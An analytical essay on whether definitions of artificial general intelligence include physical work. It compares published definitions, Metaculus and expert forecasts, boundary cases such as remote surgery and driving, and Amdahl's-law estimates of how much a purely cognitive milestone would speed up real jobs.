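Human-level AI is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the people who define it disagree about whether it has to do physical work. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in a 1997 article on military technology, wanted systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. This seems to include physical work, since factories and armies handle many physical objects, but it could also describe a system that only gives orders. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term from 2001, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can.

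### The wording of the definitions

Definitions that cover only cognitive tasks have become more common. In *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions and proposed that AGI should cover cognitive tasks, "by which we mean non-physical tasks". They thought that physical ability makes a system more general but "should not be considered a necessary prerequisite to achieving AGI". Their scale runs from "Emerging" AGI, at about the level of an unskilled person, to superintelligence, which outperforms everyone, and a system could reach the top level without any physical ability.

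In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems out of 100, with ten points for each of ten abilities taken from a standard theory of human intelligence. One version of that theory, summarized in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), has 16 broad abilities, five of which concern smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left these five out because they wanted to measure the mind itself and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

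The definition still includes vision and hearing, which are worth ten points each. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57 overall but only 4 out of 10 for vision. It also missed the one point for moving a pointer quickly and accurately, for which a sample task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. The definition therefore covers the part of Moravec's paradox about perception but leaves out most of the part about movement. Turing's test, a typed conversation, left out both.

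Google DeepMind's more recent framework counts motor control as a cognitive ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten cognitive faculties. One of them, "generation", includes writing, speaking and acting, and acting includes both controlling a computer and controlling "a body or robotic actuators". The framework leaves out touch, smell and the sense of temperature for now, because it is unclear how much these matter for intelligent behavior. Morris and Legg worked on both this framework and the 2023 one, which treated steering a robot arm as outside the cognitive tasks.

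It is still unclear whether a system without a body could pass. Burnell and colleagues compare each system with a sample of adults on every faculty, and the simplest scoring method they suggest combines the results of all tasks within a faculty. With that method, a system that wrote and spoke very well might score above most people on generation even if it could not move anything.

Forecasters usually need a definition they can apply to jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) required AGI to "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". It had to do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, be commercially available, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. FutureSearch, which tracks other people's forecasts, uses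 the looser phrase "purely cognitive labor". *Clarifying and predicting AGI* suggests a sliding scale based on time, on which a one-minute AGI beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has one minute per task.

Some milestones cover only one kind of cognitive work. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

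Other definitions, such as Nils Nilsson's proposal to test machines on the jobs people are paid to do, include physical work. The psychologist Gary Marcus listed five tasks for an AGI, one of which was to "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen". Marcus is also one of the many co-authors of *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al.), which does not include cooking. That paper uses a separate term, Replacement AI, for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

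It is unclear whether the best-known definition of AGI includes physical work. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Building houses and nursing patients are economically valuable, so the plain meaning includes physical work. But because the charter says "most", a system might meet the definition without doing any. Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant to include robots, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. That is weak evidence, because a company can change its research plans without changing what it means by AGI. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different phrase, "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

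| Definition | Key words | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | "non-physical tasks" | Left out |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI | "cognitive versatility and proficiency" | Left out, though vision and hearing count |
| Forecasting Research Institute | "every primarily non-physical occupation" | Left out |
| Burnell and colleagues | "motor movements, and computer control actions" | Partly included |
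| OpenAI's charter | "most economically valuable work" | Open |
| Marcus's kitchen task | "a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen" | Included |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, Replacement AI | "almost all tasks" | Included |

### What a robot does to the forecast

The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, and only the harder one requires a robot. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of the harder question's conditions. The easier question is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). Both questions require a single system to meet every condition.

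| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A typed Turing test, like that of the Loebner Prize contest | A two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions |
| Exams | School mathematics from pictures of the pages, and sentences with ambiguous pronouns | An average of 90 percent on questions from many fields |
| Other software skill | Exploring an Atari game after limited practice | Solving programming problems |
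| Robot | None | Assembling a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions |

Forecasters expect the system with a robot to arrive later, but the gap has been shrinking.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 (Anthony) | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| June 2026 (Metaculus) | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| Later in 2026 (Metaculus) | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

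The robot requirement cannot explain the whole gap, because the harder question also requires a much harder Turing test. Adding any uncertain condition delays a forecast, whether or not it is physical. If a system has a 50 percent chance of passing the long Turing test by a certain date, and independently a 70 percent chance of building the car, its chance of doing both is 35 percent. The date at which that chance reaches 50 percent must therefore be later.

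If the harder question would resolve no earlier than the easier one even without its robot requirement, that requirement adds at most three years and two months to the current forecast. This assumption is reasonable but not certain, because something specific to the easier question, such as the Atari game or the details of the Loebner contest (last held in 2019), could be delaying its resolution.

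The physical test is also quite lenient, because a robot has to build the car satisfactorily only once. A team could prepare for months, discard its failures and still pass, whereas a home robot has to handle plates safely every day.

The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone does not require a robot, but its forecasts are much later. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median date from superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, was 2047.

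Without the assumption, the chance by 2050 falls to about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the expert figures for 2050 and 2065, which gives a date of about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

The milestone that includes a robot is therefore forecast about twenty years earlier than the one that doesn't. The main reason is probably that "every primarily non-physical occupation" is an extremely demanding condition, since AI could surpass nearly all professionals and still miss the milestone because of a single occupation. The two forecasts also came from different people. Even so, the comparison shows that a definition's physical condition can matter less than its other requirements. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in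 2023 about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, with no exception for physical tasks, the combined forecast was 2047, the same year the superforecasters gave for non-physical work alone.

The panel's dates may well be too late. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That was about a year before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that djbinder describes. The panel also expected AI to do software tasks of three to four hours with 80 percent success at the end of 2026, but METR measured a model at just over three hours before the survey closed in May. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared many forecasts with 18 months of progress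 and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most, while experts did better but were also too slow. These mistakes were mostly about cognitive tasks with clear tests of success, so they don't show how far off the panel is about all office work.

### Reasons for leaving out physical work

The simplest reason is that AI has progressed faster at cognitive work than at physical work. Morris and colleagues observed in 2023 that physical abilities lagged behind others, and AI has since improved much faster at mathematics than at controlling household robots. A definition that requires both kinds of ability can't be met until the slower one is achieved. Until then, it would put an AI that could do every desk job in the same category as the chatbots of 2023, because neither could do physical work.

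Critics can reply that leaving out physical work repeats the early bias towards intellectual tasks. Researchers once judged machine intelligence by chess when machines could not see, and many current definitions leave out work such as plumbing, which machines still can't do. This exclusion is convenient for AI companies because it leaves out what their products do badly. If Hendrycks and colleagues had included the five sensory and motor abilities at ten points each, and GPT-5 had scored zero on all of them, its score would have fallen from 57 percent to 57/150, or 38 percent. A system with full marks on the ten cognitive abilities and zero on the other five would have scored 67 percent, although it counts as AGI under their current definition.

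However, Hendrycks and colleagues kept the ability to store new long-term memories in their definition even though GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it, so they did not simply remove whatever AI was bad at. They also state what their definition covers, which the computer chess enthusiasts did not. The objection applies better to the name "general intelligence", which suggests that nothing is missing. People who hear that a company has built it are unlikely to ask whether it can do manual work. Separate names such as "Replacement AI" help if people use them.

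Hendrycks and colleagues give a more philosophical reason, that a mind should not be rated less intelligent because of the quality of its body. An accident that paralyzes a mathematician's arms doesn't make the mathematician less intelligent. This justifies ignoring weak motors and broken cameras, but not dexterity, because much of dexterity is in the brain. Damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, can make a person clumsy even though the muscles still work. Similarly, when a robot can fold a towel under a person's remote control but not under its own program, the limitation is in the program rather than the hand.

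Another objection is that intelligence needs a body. Morris and colleagues accept that a machine may have to act in the physical world to learn what some cognitive tasks require. But this would be a fact about how to build an AGI, and a definition only has to specify what an AGI can do. If common sense requires a body, a system that never had one will fail the cognitive tests and be excluded without a separate physical requirement. The success of language models has also made the objection less persuasive than it was in Brooks's day.

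The strongest argument for a purely cognitive milestone is that AI could speed up AI research before robots are any good. This research consists mostly of reading, programming, running experiments on computers and interpreting the results. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI says it expects AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Recursive AI" for a system that can do all of this research by itself. A forecaster who waited for a competent robot cook before announcing human-level AI could miss the point at which AI began to improve itself.

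The best objection is that AI research has physical inputs. Experiments run on chips, and people have to build the chip factories, data centers and power stations. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, researchers would still have to wait for computing time. But existing chips would remain available, and better methods can get more out of them. The physical inputs therefore limit how much AI research can speed up, but they don't prevent the speedup from starting.

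Physical work also depends on manufacturing and regulation. A company can copy a program onto a million computers, but it has to build each robot. Factories worldwide install roughly half a million industrial robots a year, so making 100 million at that rate would take 200 years. If production doubled every two years, it would still take about 13 years. Governments also have to decide where robots may drive, operate on patients or work beside people.

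These delays are a poor reason to leave physical work out of a definition of capability. Morris and colleagues themselves say that a definition should depend on what a system can do, regardless of whether anybody has deployed it. By that rule, one robot that could do a plumber's whole job in a test would be enough to show that AI can do plumbing, even if no factory could make a second robot. Regulation doesn't separate cognitive from physical work very neatly either, since many countries also require a license to practice law or prescribe medicine.

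Manufacturing and regulation matter more for forecasts of employment, where the objection is that "all human work" includes manual work. A forecast of when the economy will no longer need human labor has to account for robots, the factories that make them, and permits. A cognitive milestone cannot show when this will happen and was never meant to, but newspapers and politicians often treat AGI dates as dates for the end of work.

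Finally, cognitive tests are easier to run than physical ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits definitions like that of Hendrycks and colleagues with building on a century of work on testing people. An evaluator can send the same thousand questions to a new model in an afternoon and compare the answers with human scores. A fair test of household robots needs rooms, objects, people to reset them and a decision about which robot body to use.

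Convenience also led Turing and Shannon to choose chess, and it carries the same danger here. Morris and colleagues warn against relying on measures that are easy to automate but may miss the skills people value. Burnell and colleagues write that cognitive tests can't replace testing a system in the job it will do. It is reasonable to start with cognitive tests because they are convenient, but their convenience doesn't show that the untested abilities matter less.

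### Four jobs near the boundary

In September 2001, the surgeon Jacques Marescaux, in New York, removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg by steering a surgical robot over a fiber-optic line. He received and sent only information. If a cognitive task is anything a person could do through a computer, remote surgery is one. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as one that helps with information-processing tasks, and remote surgery seems to fit this too. Yet the operation required cutting and moving tissue, which makes it physical.

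Both descriptions are correct because one covers only the surgeon and the other covers the whole operation. Driving and laboratory work raise the same problem, so it helps to ask two more questions about each case.

| Case | Does the result require moving things in the world? | Who or what controls the fine movements? |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon operating remotely | Yes | The surgeon |
| Driver | Yes | The driver |
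| Chemist directing a robot laboratory | Yes | The laboratory's machines |
| Software that reads a screen and moves a cursor | No | The software, but only on the screen |

In the surgeon's case, the robot copies hand movements and contributes no judgment. An AI that replaced the surgeon would need the same sensorimotor skill, even though it would send only data. It makes sense to call this physical work. *Levels of AGI* counts only non-physical tasks, so it would not require this skill, but Burnell and colleagues would count it as motor control.

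Driving requires much less dexterity than many other physical tasks, because the car does the moving. But a driving system also has to respond in time, and Burnell and colleagues use this as an example of why a correct answer may not be enough. At 100 kilometers an hour, a car travels about 140 meters in the five seconds a slow system might need to identify a pedestrian. Driving is physical by the usual definitions, but it was automated in some cities before most office jobs were. A forecaster who assumed that all physical work would be automated late would have been wrong about driving.

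A chemist can send instructions, such as a list of liquids, volumes and temperatures, to machines that carry out the movements. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the system planned and carried out two well-known types of reaction. Designing the experiment is cognitive work, even though the experiment is physical. This works only for procedures the machines already support. When a tube cracks or a powder clogs a nozzle, somebody has to do the physical work of fixing it.

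AI software that operates a computer through its screen does no physical work, so all the definitions above that leave out physical work still cover this task. But the software has to recognize small objects on the screen and click them accurately, much as a person does by hand, and current models still make visual errors that people rarely make. The line between cognitive and physical work therefore differs from Moravec's line between what was easy and hard for machines, because some of what he considered hard, such as visual perception, counts as cognitive.

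### How much a cognitive milestone would change

Suppose an electrician spends ten hours on a job, four on planning, pricing and paperwork and six on wiring. If AI does the four hours of cognitive work instantly, the job still takes six hours. The electrician can then finish five jobs in the time that three used to take, which is the most that speeding up the cognitive work alone can achieve.

The general rule is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share *p* of the time becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

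1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. With *p* at 0.4, making the cognitive part ten times as fast gives a speed-up of 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56, so most of the possible gain comes early. The limit depends heavily on how much physical work is left. If 80 percent of the time is cognitive, the limit is 5, and at 95 percent it is 20.

The limit assumes that the physical part stays the same. A better plan might reduce the wiring to five hours, which would double the electrician's speed. The effect could be larger in a laboratory, where good reasoning can make some experiments unnecessary. Suppose a chemist spends four hours on design and six at the bench. If AI takes over the design and halves the number of experiments needed, the work takes three hours instead of ten. Cognitive AI can therefore speed up physical work by more than the simple calculation suggests, though someone still has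 to do the remaining physical work.

The jobs that people can do from home are a starting point for estimating how much of the economy a cognitive milestone covers. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37 percent of jobs in the United States, accounting for 46 percent of wages, could be done entirely at home. They excluded occupations in which, for example, people work outdoors every day or handling objects is very important. The share of such home-based jobs is lower in poorer countries, where more people work in farming and other manual jobs.

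Being able to work from home is only a rough sign that a job is cognitive. An estimate based on remote work misses some cognitive jobs, such as those of Erdil's pharmacists, who work in person but need little dexterity. It also misses the cognitive part of manual jobs, such as an electrician's paperwork. If the other 63 percent of jobs were, hypothetically, one-fifth cognitive, the cognitive share of all work would rise from 37 percent to about 50 percent.

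Whether an AI needs physical ability to do "most economically valuable work", as OpenAI's charter puts it, may depend on how one counts the cognitive parts of physical jobs, such as an electrician's paperwork. Measured by American wages, an AI that did only remote jobs, but all of them, would cover 46 percent of the value, slightly less than most. If it also did the cognitive fifth of all the other jobs, the total would be 46 + 0.2 × 54, or about 57 percent, and it could meet the definition with no physical ability. OpenAI may have less need to settle this than it once did. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Sam Altman published in April put less emphasis on a future AGI and more on AI's present effects.
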